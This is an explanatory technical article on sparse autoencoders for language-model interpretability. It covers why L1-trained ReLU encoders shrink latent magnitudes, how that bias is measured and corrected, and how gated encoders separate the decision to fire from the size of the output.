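# Separating feature detection from feature magnitude in gated, JumpReLU and TopK sparse autoencoders

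## What a sparse autoencoder's encoder computes

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, into pieces a person can recognise. As the language model processes text, each layer produces a new list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). The list at one place in the model, for one token, is called an activation vector. A vector of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space.

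Reading such a vector one number at a time often fails when the numbers are the outputs of a layer's neurons, because many neurons look polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes that this happens because a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A feature is some property of the input, such as French text or a mention of a dog. On this account, each feature has its own direction in the space, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, so some of the feature directions must overlap, but in a large space the overlap can be slight. The essay *How much superposition is there?* puts the interference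 among a billion directions in 2,048 dimensions, the width of the small model Gemma 2B, at about 0.14, where perpendicular directions would score 0.

Overlap does little harm when few features are present at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features, each present with probability p, share a single number. The first feature adds 1 to it and the second subtracts 1. The readout treats a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second. It fails only when both are present and cancel, which happens with probability p². If each feature is present in one of every hundred inputs, the readout fails on one in ten thousand. The scheme works because of the cut-off at zero. A purely linear readout does far worse and never explains more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the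 two become.

Researchers now dispute whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the famously tangled neurons of the image model InceptionV1 resulted from ordinary, mostly fixable problems, and that people can now understand most neurons in current models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's MLP neurons form as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders provide. There is also evidence for superposition. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted the neurons that 23 open models need per token and found that the largest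 Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

The case for sparse autoencoders doesn't depend on this argument. Many of them take their input from the residual stream, the running total to which a model's layers add their outputs, and the residual stream has no neurons of its own. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) points out that a faithful, sparse, interpretable description would be useful even if the superposition hypothesis were false.

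### Encoder and decoder

If activation vectors are sums of a few directions from a long list, one can try to learn the list. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation vector $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Here $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset, the $d_i$ are learned directions, and $f_i(x)$ is the amount of direction $d_i$ in the sum. The amounts are never negative, and nearly all are zero for any one input. The number of directions, M, is usually many times n. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used up to 16 million directions for GPT-4. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) used about 131,000 for the open model Gemma 2 9B, and the autoencoders they picked for human inspection averaged roughly 20, 75 or 150 nonzero amounts per token.

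The encoder computes the amounts $f_i(x)$ from $x$, and the decoder adds up the directions in those amounts. Each index $i$ stands for one latent, a hidden unit that reads along an encoder direction $w_i$ and writes along a decoder direction $d_i$. Many papers call these units "features". "Latent" is used here because it doesn't assume that a learned unit corresponds to anything the model itself uses, which is what the research is trying to find out.

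For every latent the encoder first computes a score, which most papers call the pre-activation:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i .$$

The score $z_i$ is high when $x$ has a large component in the direction $w_i$, and the constant $b_i$ shifts the score up or down. Some designs first subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ from $x$, which only changes the constant. The original design applies a ReLU to the score, which replaces negative values with zero, so $f_i(x) = \max(0, z_i)$.

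Sparse coding, the older method that sparse autoencoders approximate, runs a new search for a good sparse combination for each $x$. The encoder is much faster because it replaces that search with one matrix multiplication and a cut-off. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' paper on gated autoencoders argues that this is also more realistic, because a model probably can't run an iterative search on its own activations either, and so may be unable to use a feature that only such a search could find. As Shi and colleagues note, the paper doesn't test this empirically.

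Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two terms:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x) .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the amounts, where the researcher picks λ. The researcher wants to keep L0 low, which is the number of latents with a nonzero amount on a given input (papers usually report its average over many inputs). But L0 changes in whole steps, so it has no slope for gradient descent to follow. The L1 penalty is a stand-in that does have one. Halving every amount and doubling the length of every $d_i$ would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers usually hold every $d_i$ at length 1.

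Some latents permanently stop firing during training. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. They saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, compared with 7% in the 16-million-latent autoencoder they trained with countermeasures. Dead latents contribute nothing to reconstruction, so a sparse autoencoder can have far fewer working latents than its nominal size suggests.

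### Detection and magnitude

The amount $f_i(x)$ answers two questions at once. Is latent i present in this input? If so, how strongly? Writing the two answers separately gives

$$f_i(x) = s_i(x)\, m_i(x),$$

where $s_i(x)$ is 1 if the latent fires and 0 if it does not, and $m_i(x)$ is its magnitude, a positive size that matters only when $s_i(x)$ is 1. The list of all the $s_i(x)$ is the on/off code of the input. For a ReLU encoder both factors come from the same score: $s_i$ is 1 exactly when $z_i$ is above zero, and $m_i$ is $z_i$ itself.

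Every encoder in this family can be written as an on/off factor times a size factor. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) describes the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders as one operation, which keeps the scores of a selected set of latents and sets the rest to zero. The three differ in how they select that set. A gated encoder is explicitly built as a product of the two factors, with a separate formula for each.

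The case for separating detection from magnitude starts with the L1 penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue in the gated paper that detection needs the penalty to keep the code sparse, but that the penalty only biases the magnitudes. It makes them systematically too small, an error known as shrinkage.

Even without a sparsity penalty, a latent can correctly detect a feature but get its magnitude wrong. For example, suppose three directions lie in a plane at 120° to one another, an arrangement Shi and colleagues also use, so that the dot product of any two is −½. Suppose also that each latent reads along its own direction with $b_i = 0$.

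- If $x = d_1$, the three scores are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU removes the two negative scores and the answer is exactly right.
- If $x = d_1 + d_2$, the scores are ½, ½ and −1. The correct two latents fire, but each at half its true size.
- If $x = d_1 + 0.4\,d_2$, the scores are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. Now the second latent does not fire at all, and the first is too small.

On the second input, the encoder activates exactly the right features but gets a magnitude wrong. On the third, it also makes a detection error, because the strong feature's overlap with the weak one pushes the weak one's score below zero.

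People use the on/off code to label latents ("this latent fires on French text") and to connect them when tracing a circuit. The magnitudes determine how well the decoder reconstructs $x$ and how strong an intervention is when someone turns a latent up or down.

### Firing regions and pattern regions

To picture detection, suppose activation vectors have two coordinates, so that each is a point in the plane, and take one ReLU latent with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = -1$. Its score is zero along the line $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 = 1$, which is the latent's firing boundary. The latent fires on the side of the line away from the origin, and this half of the plane is its firing region. For example, it fires at (3, 1), where the score is 1.6, but not at (0, 1), where the score is −0.2. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls the firing region the latent's receptive field, a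 term from neuroscience.

The same line is also the magnitude origin, the place from which the latent's magnitude is measured. In the firing region, the magnitude at a point is its perpendicular distance from the line, so moving parallel to the line doesn't change it. In n dimensions, the line becomes a flat surface called a hyperplane. A ReLU latent uses a single hyperplane to determine both whether it fires and how large its magnitude is, so moving the hyperplane to make the latent fire less often also changes every magnitude.

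If a second latent's line crosses the first, the two lines divide the sheet into four pieces, where neither latent fires, only the first fires, only the second fires, or both fire. Each piece is a pattern region, the set of all inputs that share one on/off code. The first latent's firing region is made up of two of these pieces. In general, a latent's firing region is the union of all pattern regions whose code has that latent on. The shapes of the pieces depend on the selection rule.

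What happens inside a piece is plain. If S is the set of latents that fire there, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \in S} m_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

and for all the encoders above each $m_i(x)$ is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $x$ plus a constant. So within one pattern region the whole autoencoder is an affine map, a matrix multiplication and a shift. Everything nonlinear about it happens at the borders, where a latent switches on or off.

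### Measuring fidelity

Researchers use two main measures of how faithful a reconstruction is. The first stays inside the activation space. The fraction of variance unexplained is the average squared error divided by the error of a baseline that always predicts the average activation vector $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2} .$$

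Zero means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no better than the average. Gao and colleagues report the same quantity as normalised mean squared error.

The second measure is how much the error increases the language model's loss, its average penalty for poor predictions of the next token. Researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace the true activation $x$ with $\hat{x}$ partway through, and let the later layers continue. The loss normally rises, and the score is the size of that rise. The two measures can conflict because squared error weights a direction by how much activations vary along it, not by how much the model depends on it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary sparse autoencoder had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction. Disturbing that direction at tokens after the first hardly changed the model's output.

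Many papers rescale the rise in loss into a percentage called loss recovered. Write $L(x)$ for the model's normal loss, $L(\hat{x})$ for its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $L(0)$ for its loss when zeros replace the activation. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L(\hat{x}) - L(x)}{L(0) - L(x)} .$$

This number can be misleading because zeroing the residual stream damages a language model so badly that the denominator is huge, and even a poor reconstruction scores well. The 16-million-latent autoencoder of Gao and colleagues recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this formula, but the resulting loss is what they would expect from a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Some researchers use the average activation instead of zeros, so their percentages are not comparable with the others.

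A fidelity score is meaningful only alongside its L0, since an autoencoder can nearly always reconstruct $x$ better by firing more latents. Researchers therefore train autoencoders of one type at several sparsity settings, for instance by varying λ, and plot fidelity against L0 to get a trade-off curve. One type of encoder beats another if its curve shows a smaller error at the same L0 or, equivalently, the same error at a lower L0. Researchers must also decide how large each autoencoder may be. Gated autoencoders take up to 50% more compute to train than plain ones of the same width, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the plain ones 50% more latents to even out the compute.

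A good curve does not prove that the latents are good. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an autoencoder with unlimited latents, exactly one of which fires per input. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping a separate direction for every possible activation, but nobody would learn anything from it. Less extreme cases occur in practice. Shi and colleagues cite a test by Korznikov and colleagues on synthetic data, where the true directions were known. BatchTopK and JumpReLU, two of the newer encoder types, explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions closely matched a learned one.

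## Why a ReLU encoder underestimates magnitudes

A ReLU encoder underestimates latent magnitudes for two separate reasons. First, the L1 penalty makes the training loss lowest at a magnitude below the true one, so even an encoder that could output the true magnitude learns a smaller one. Second, the ReLU uses the same hyperplane as both the threshold for firing and the zero point for measuring magnitude, which would shrink magnitudes under any sparsity penalty.

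### The penalty

Take an autoencoder with a single latent whose decoder direction has length 1, and an input that contains exactly 1 unit of that direction. If the latent outputs $f$, the training loss is

$$(1 - f)^2 + \lambda f .$$

Its slope is $-2(1-f) + \lambda$, which is zero at

$$f = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2} .$$

With λ = 1, the best output is therefore ½, the example Rajamanoharan and colleagues use in the gated paper. A perfect reconstruction would have a loss of 1, all of it penalty, while an output of ½ has a loss of ¾, made up of ¼ squared error and ½ penalty. The latent fires in both cases, so halving the output does not increase sparsity.

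The amount of shrinkage does not depend on how common the feature is. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, let the feature appear with probability p. The expected loss is then p times the expression above, so its minimum does not move. If the true amount is g instead of 1, the minimum is at g − λ/2. The penalty therefore subtracts the same constant whatever the true amount, and a feature whose true amount is below λ/2 gets an activation of zero.

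The same rule holds for many latents at once if their decoder directions are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. Set $b_{\text{dec}}$ to zero and let $z_i = d_i \cdot x$ be the true amount of direction i in x. Expanding the squared error produces no cross terms, because $d_i \cdot d_j = 0$ for different latents, so the loss splits into one piece per latent:

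$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i = \sum_i \left[ (z_i - f_i)^2 + \lambda f_i \right] + \text{constant}.$$

The constant is the part of x that none of the directions can reach. Each bracket is the one-latent problem again, with the condition that $f_i$ can't be negative. If $z_i$ is below λ/2, the bracket only grows as $f_i$ rises from zero, so zero is best. Otherwise the best value is $z_i - \lambda/2$. Together,

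$$f_i = \max\!\left(z_i - \frac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\right).$$

Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. It sets values below the cut-off to zero and subtracts the cut-off from the rest. With λ = 0.4, the cut-off is 0.2, and the rule would have the following effect on four example latents.

| True amount | After soft thresholding | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.8 | 7% |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 20% |
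| 0.3 | 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100% |

In the orthonormal case, a ReLU encoder can compute this rule exactly, with $w_i = d_i$ and $b_i = -\lambda/2$. The underestimate therefore comes from the loss, which is minimized when each active value is reduced by $\lambda/2$. Hard thresholding would zero the same small values and leave the others unchanged. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman et al., 2026) draws the same contrast for its own encoder, whose thresholds determine which latents fire but are not subtracted from the magnitudes.

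In a real dictionary the directions overlap, so the subtraction depends on the angles between them. Suppose two latents both belong in the reconstruction and their directions have dot product c. Minimising the loss over both amounts together reduces each by λ/(2(1 + c)). If the directions are perpendicular, the reduction is λ/2 again. If they are 120° apart, as in the previous section's example, c is −½ and the reduction doubles to λ. If they are less than 90° apart, it is smaller than λ/2.

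Statisticians already knew this. Minimising a squared error plus an L1 penalty over a fixed set of directions is the lasso ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator"), a regression method that Robert Tibshirani published in 1996. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) treats a sparse autoencoder as a network that learns to approximate the lasso's solution in a single pass.

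Chaudhry and colleagues also give a reason to expect more shrinkage in language models than the orthonormal case suggests. The classical guarantees that the lasso selects the right inputs require that the absent inputs not correlate too strongly with the present ones. They argue that an overcomplete dictionary for a language model necessarily violates this condition. Keeping correlated latents out of the code then takes a large λ, which also shrinks the magnitudes of the latents that belong there. On Pythia 70M, a small open language model, their plain L1 autoencoders lost up to about 25% of magnitude at an L0 of about 22.

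### The firing boundary as the magnitude origin

The second cause is easiest to see after rewriting the ReLU latent. Let $m$ be the length of its encoder direction $w$, let $u = w/m$ be the same direction at length 1, and let $t = -b/m$. Then

$$f(x) = \max(0,\, w \cdot x + b) = m \cdot \max(0,\, u \cdot x - t) .$$

The projection of $x$ onto the encoder direction is $u \cdot x$. The latent fires when this projection exceeds the threshold $t$, and its magnitude is the slope $m$ times the distance past $t$. Raising $t$ by $δ$ to make the latent fire less often therefore lowers its magnitude by $mδ$ on every input that still makes it fire.

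In superposition, interference from other features usually makes the projection nonzero even when the feature is absent, and this is the only reason to raise t. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give a toy example in an appendix to the gated paper. A feature is on half the time. When it is off, the projection follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, to represent interference. When it is on, the projection has mean 2 and variance ¼, so it is mostly between 1 and 3.

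With a threshold of 0, the latent outputs the projection itself, so the magnitudes are right, but it also fires in 50% of the cases where the feature is off. Raising the threshold to 1 cuts these false firings to about 16% and still catches about 98% of the cases where the feature is on. However, the latent then outputs about 1 on average when the feature is on, instead of the correct 2.

Doubling the slope restores the average output, but it also doubles the spread around that average. The table shows the latent's output for three typical projections when the feature is on.

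| Setting | Fires when off | Fires when on | Output at 1.5 | Output at 2 | Output at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0, slope 1 | 50% | almost 100% | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Threshold 1, slope 1 | 16% | 98% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Threshold 1, slope 2 | 16% | 98% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Threshold 1, slope 1, measured from 0 | 16% | 98% | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

With slope 2, the outputs spread twice as widely as the projections, so the latent underestimates weak instances of the feature and overestimates strong ones. Excluding the 2% of cases that the latent misses, even the best slope, 1.8, leaves an average squared error of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for slope 2 and 1 for slope 1.

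In the last row, the latent fires only above 1 but measures its magnitude from 0. A ReLU can't do this because it has only one number to set both the threshold and the point it measures from. Using two numbers gives every true firing the correct magnitude, but it doesn't remove the remaining false firings. Their average magnitude is now about 1.5, compared with about 0.5 when the latent measures from its threshold.

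The toy example understates the ReLU's problem in one respect, because few features in a language model are on half the time. If the toy feature were on in 1% of cases, about 94% of the firings at threshold 1 would be false. A latent for a rare feature therefore needs a higher threshold, which with a ReLU means subtracting more from the activation. The opening diagram in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' JumpReLU paper illustrates the same effect of lowering a ReLU's encoder bias.

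Rajamanoharan and colleagues never tested the example on a real model and warn that it "could be totally off". It assumes that the feature varies continuously, but they suspect that most features are essentially yes-or-no, with the magnitude reflecting the model's confidence. It also holds the encoder direction fixed, while a real autoencoder can learn a better one. They also note that a threshold of 0 would be good for reconstruction, and that its only drawback is that too many latents fire. The geometry therefore causes shrinkage only when something raises the threshold, as the L1 penalty does in a plain autoencoder.

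The L1 penalty only weakly discourages small false activations, because it is proportional to their size. Rajamanoharan and colleagues speculate that ReLU latents therefore end up with a compromise threshold, which is low enough to preserve strong activations but also lets noise through. This would fit the common observation that a latent's strongest activations share a clear meaning while those near zero do not.

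### How large the bias is

To measure shrinkage in trained autoencoders, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the relative reconstruction bias, γ. It is the number by which one should divide all of an autoencoder's reconstructions to bring them as close as possible to the inputs:

$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma'} \mathbb{E}\,\left\lVert \frac{\hat{x}}{\gamma'} - x \right\rVert^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]} .$$

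The second form follows from expanding the square and setting the derivative to zero. An unbiased autoencoder has γ = 1, and shrinkage makes γ less than 1. In the one-latent example with λ = 1, the reconstruction is half the input, so γ = ¼ ÷ ½ = ½.

γ distinguishes shrinkage from omission, which a simpler comparison of the lengths of $\hat{x}$ and $x$ would not do. Suppose $x$ is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the autoencoder reconstructs the first exactly and misses the second. The reconstruction is 29% shorter than the input, but γ is 1 because the autoencoder doesn't underestimate the part it includes.

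However, γ is a poor measure of shrinkage in weak latents, because strong ones dominate the squared lengths. If the four amounts in the soft-thresholding table all belonged to one input, γ would be 0.92, even though one amount shrank by two thirds and another fell to zero.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues report γ for dozens of plain L1 autoencoders, each with 196,608 latents, that they trained on the open model Gemma-7B. A selection:

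| Where the activations come from | L0 | Latents alive | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 6 | 15 | 97% | 0.72 |
| Attention output, layer 6 | 55 | 99.7% | 0.85 |
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 14 | 98% | 0.81 |
| Residual stream, layer 20 | 10 | 93% | 0.77 |
| Residual stream, layer 20 | 46 | 99.9% | 0.87 |
| MLP output, layer 20 | 16 | 97% | 0.85 |
| MLP output, layer 20 | 57 | 97% | 0.89 |
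| Residual stream, layer 6 | 19 | 5% | 1.61 |
| Residual stream, layer 20 | 50 | 9% | 2.18 |
| Residual stream, layer 27 | 36 | 2% | 1.56 |

γ was between 0.72 and 0.89 in every run with at least 90% of its latents alive. The bias was generally worse in the sparser autoencoders, as expected if a larger λ subtracts more. At γ = 0.72, the best single correction would enlarge every reconstruction by 39%.

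In the last three rows, the reconstructions look too long. The penalty can't explain this, since it only pulls magnitudes down. In all three runs, though, a large share of the latents are dead. Of all the Gemma-7B runs with γ above 1, only one had more than 36% of its latents alive (an MLP autoencoder at layer 6, with 70% alive and a γ of 1.19). Perhaps the few live latents have to represent many features that they fit badly. But dead latents don't always push γ above 1, since another layer-20 run with only 3% of its latents alive had a γ of 0.95. It seems safest to treat a γ above 1 as a sign that training went wrong. A γ close to 1 in a run with many dead latents is also poor evidence that the run is free of shrinkage.

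The bias also depends on the model and the site. On another open model, Pythia-2.8B, γ was between 0.92 and 1.02 for the residual stream. For attention outputs it was between 0.75 and 0.93, except in one extremely sparse run (an average of 0.3 latents firing per token), where it was 0.55.

Since γ describes whole reconstructions, it can't show what happens to individual magnitudes. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) examined these directly using Gao and colleagues' test. Bal trained 128-latent autoencoders on a tiny synthetic model that represents 22 features in 8 dimensions. For 5,000 new activations, Bal then froze the decoder and the set of latents that fired, and searched for the magnitudes that gave the best reconstruction.

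In the L1 autoencoder, the magnitudes rose by 22.5% on average, and the squared error fell by 91%. Bal ran the same test on a TopK autoencoder of nearly equal L0, which keeps the k largest scores and trains without a penalty. Its average magnitude changed by 0.05%, which Bal could not distinguish from zero. Its error still fell by 65%, so many of its magnitudes were also wrong, but not in a consistent direction. The comparison doesn't separate the two causes of shrinkage, because the L1 autoencoder has both the penalty and the shared boundary, while the TopK autoencoder has neither.

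### Correcting the magnitudes after training

If the penalty only made the magnitudes too small, one could train with it, switch it off, and then correct the magnitudes. Wright and Sharkey tried this on Pythia-70M, with one autoencoder of 2,048 latents for each of the six layers. Before the correction, the reconstructions in five layers were on average only 84% to 89% as long as the inputs, though some of that gap may come from missing features. They gave each latent a multiplier between the encoder and the decoder and trained the multipliers without a penalty. They kept the encoder frozen, so the same latents fired on the same inputs as before.

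Tuning the multipliers alone cut the squared error by 6%. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the language model is about the next token, is higher when the model runs on reconstructions than when it runs on the original activations, and the tuning closed about 16% of this gap. Retraining the decoder's directions and offset as well raised these figures to about 9% and 24%. Wright and Sharkey also tried retraining parts of the encoder, but sparsity then fell drastically because there was no longer a penalty to keep the latents off.

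These gains are modest, with more than nine tenths of the squared error remaining after the best correction. This may be partly because the penalty subtracts a constant, while the correction multiplies what remains. Multiplying can restore the average only by increasing the spread, as doubling the slope did in the toy example.

Wright and Sharkey tested whether the constant subtraction occurs. Their loss divides the squared error by the number of dimensions, which makes the predicted subtraction about 0.51 with their settings. If every latent loses the same amount, weak latents should need the largest multipliers, and it shouldn't matter how often a latent fires. In layer 5, the correlation between a latent's multiplier and the logarithm of its strength was −0.71, which supports the first prediction. But the correlation between the multiplier and the logarithm of the firing frequency was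 0.79, which clearly contradicts the second.

Wright and Sharkey discuss another source of small magnitudes, regression dilution, in which noise in a regression's input lowers the learned slope. Interference between features is noise of this kind. But the dilution affects the encoder, which stayed frozen during tuning, so they did not expect it to show up in the multipliers. The effect of frequency remains unexplained.

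Rajamanoharan and colleagues object more fundamentally that an L1 penalty may make an autoencoder learn worse encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling its magnitudes doesn't change. Wright and Sharkey's fullest correction retrained the decoder directions but kept the encoder directions fixed, and the decoder directions hardly changed (their average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.98). Rajamanoharan and colleagues later tuned a scale and a shift for each latent of a frozen autoencoder, which removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to a gated autoencoder.

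There is also direct evidence that the penalty affects which directions an autoencoder learns. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) added an L1 penalty to TopK autoencoders in an experiment on GPT-2. Without the penalty, an autoencoder can rebuild the dominant direction, the one in which activations vary most, using either one latent that points along it or several that point partly along it and whose sideways parts cancel. Two latents at 45° on either side need magnitudes that add up to 1.41 to match a single aligned latent with a magnitude of 1, so the L1 penalty favours the single latent. Adding the penalty made the latents more similar across training runs with different random seeds, even in the parts of their directions unrelated to the dominant one. That may well be an improvement, but it means that correcting the magnitudes afterwards doesn't produce the autoencoder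 that training without the penalty would have produced.

Statisticians have two kinds of remedy for shrinkage in the lasso. As Wright and Sharkey note, one can use the lasso to select the inputs and then refit the regression without the penalty, which closely resembles their own method. The adaptive lasso instead changes the penalty. It first estimates each coefficient, then penalises those with large estimates less, so the largest coefficients are hardly shrunk.

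Computing a first estimate for every input would be too slow for a sparse autoencoder, so Chaudhry and colleagues use a running average of each latent's activity to adjust the penalties during training, while the directions can still change. They add a second penalty on the squared magnitudes to keep the solution stable. In their theory, the adaptive weights remove the shrinkage, but the squared penalty brings some back. On Pythia 70M, at an L0 of about 128, their method scored 0.88 on their own measure of shrinkage, where higher is better, while TopK scored 0.95. Their method also explained 85% of the variance, compared with 90% for TopK, but left only 3% of latents dead, compared with 12% for TopK.

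## Gated encoders: one path for on or off, another for size

Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed the gated encoder in April 2024 to keep the L1 penalty from affecting the magnitudes during training, instead of correcting them afterwards. Each latent gets two scores instead of one. The gate score determines whether the latent fires, and the magnitude score determines how large its output is if it does.

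### The two paths

Both paths start by subtracting the decoder's offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the activation. The gate path then computes

$$s(x) = \mathbb{1}\big[\pi(x) > 0\big], \qquad \pi(x) = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}} .$$

Row i of the matrix $W_{\text{gate}}$ is the direction along which latent i's gate reads the activation, and $\pi_i(x)$ is its gate score. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot > 0]$ is a step function, which gives 1 for a positive score and 0 for any other. The magnitude path is an ordinary ReLU encoder with weights of its own:

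$$m(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big) .$$

For each latent, the encoder multiplies the outputs of the two paths: $f_i(x) = s_i(x)\, m_i(x)$. The decoder is the same as in a plain autoencoder.

Suppose three latents have gate scores of 0.2, −0.5 and 3, and magnitude scores of 1.7, 2.4 and −0.3. Their outputs are 1.7, 0 and 0. The second latent has the largest magnitude score, but its gate is closed. The third latent's gate is open, but its output is 0 because its magnitude score is negative. The step function uses only the sign of a gate score, so a score of 0.01 opens the gate as fully as a score of 100.

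### Why the obvious loss fails

To penalise only detection, one might keep the reconstruction error and apply the L1 penalty to the gates:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i s_i(x) .$$

Each $s_i$ is 0 or 1, so the sum simply counts the open gates. That is almost exactly L0, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The reconstruction error can't train the gates either. If a small change to $W_{\text{gate}}$ or $b_{\text{gate}}$ moves a gate score from −0.30 to −0.29, the gate stays closed and the error stays the same, even when opening that gate would greatly reduce it. (The same team later trained against such a count by substituting a chosen slope for the missing one.)

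The loss that Rajamanoharan and colleagues use instead has three terms:

$$\underbrace{\lVert x - \hat{x}(f(x)) \rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\pi_i(x))}_{\text{L1 penalty}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(\pi(x))) \rVert^2}_{\text{auxiliary reconstruction}} .$$

The reconstruction term measures the error of the autoencoder's actual output. It trains the magnitude path and the decoder, but its gradient cannot pass through the step function, so it does not reach the gate.

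The L1 penalty applies to the gate scores before the step, with negative scores set to zero. Unlike the step's output, these rectified scores have a nonzero slope when positive, so the penalty pushes them down.

The auxiliary term counteracts the sparsity penalty by raising a gate score when its latent would help reconstruct the input. It feeds the rectified gate scores to the decoder as if they were magnitudes and measures how well they reconstruct the input. The term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it adapts the gate to the decoder's directions without changing them.

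When the two paths have separate weights, the terms train these parameters:

| Term | $W_{\text{gate}}$, $b_{\text{gate}}$ | $W_{\text{mag}}$, $b_{\text{mag}}$ | Decoder directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | no | yes | yes |
| L1 penalty | yes | no | no |
| Auxiliary reconstruction | yes | no | no |

The auxiliary term looks odd because the gate scores don't need to reconstruct anything. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, raised this in the comments on Rajamanoharan and colleagues' announcement of the paper and called the term unprincipled. Rohin Shah, a coauthor of the paper, replied that without it only the L1 penalty would reach the gate, and the easiest way to minimize that penalty is to switch every latent off. The slope of the penalty with respect to the gate's bias, $b_{\text{gate}}$, is λ times the share of inputs on which the gate is open. This is never negative,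 so without the auxiliary term, gradient descent lowers the bias until the gate never opens.

An experiment on a later variant supports this. When Wieciech and colleagues removed the auxiliary term from their sign-aware gated autoencoder, 98% of the latents died and only about two fired per token.

Marks also pointed out that the penalty and the auxiliary term add up to the loss of a plain L1 autoencoder, apart from the frozen decoder. In effect, a gated autoencoder trains a plain encoder inside itself and uses it only as a detector. Senthooran Rajamanoharan agreed that this was the idea. L1 training was already known to teach an encoder which features are present, even though it shrinks their magnitudes. He added that a better auxiliary task might well exist. Shah mentioned the alternative of replacing the step with a smooth function such as a sigmoid and keeping the simple loss. But a sigmoid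 never reaches exactly zero, so another rule would have to switch the latents off.

If a latent's gate score is negative on every input, none of the three loss terms gives it a gradient, because the rectified score is flat at zero and the closed gate blocks the reconstruction error. Such a latent is dead and can't recover by gradient descent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore used resampling, which periodically gives new starting weights to latents that almost never fire.

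### What the penalty still affects

In the single-latent example from the previous section, the input contains exactly 1 unit of the latent's direction and λ = 1. With a gated encoder, the gate score π minimises $(1 - \pi)^2 + \pi$, so it shrinks to ½, just as the plain latent's output did. The magnitude m minimises $(1 - m)^2$, so it settles at 1. Because the gate score is still positive, the latent fires and outputs the correct amount.

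With perpendicular directions of length 1, the whole dictionary behaves this way. The gate scores follow the soft-thresholding rule, which subtracts λ/2 from each true amount, and the magnitudes equal the true amounts. The product of the two is hard thresholding. For the four example latents of the previous section, with λ = 0.4:

| True amount | Gate score | Plain L1 output | Gated output |
|---|---|---|---|
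| 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The latent with a true amount of 0.1 stays off in both designs. The L1 penalty still sets the cut-off for firing, and a larger λ raises it. In this idealised case, a gated encoder detects the same features as a plain one and improves only their magnitudes. In a real dictionary, detection can also differ, because the directions overlap and the decoder learns them from the reconstruction error without the L1 penalty.

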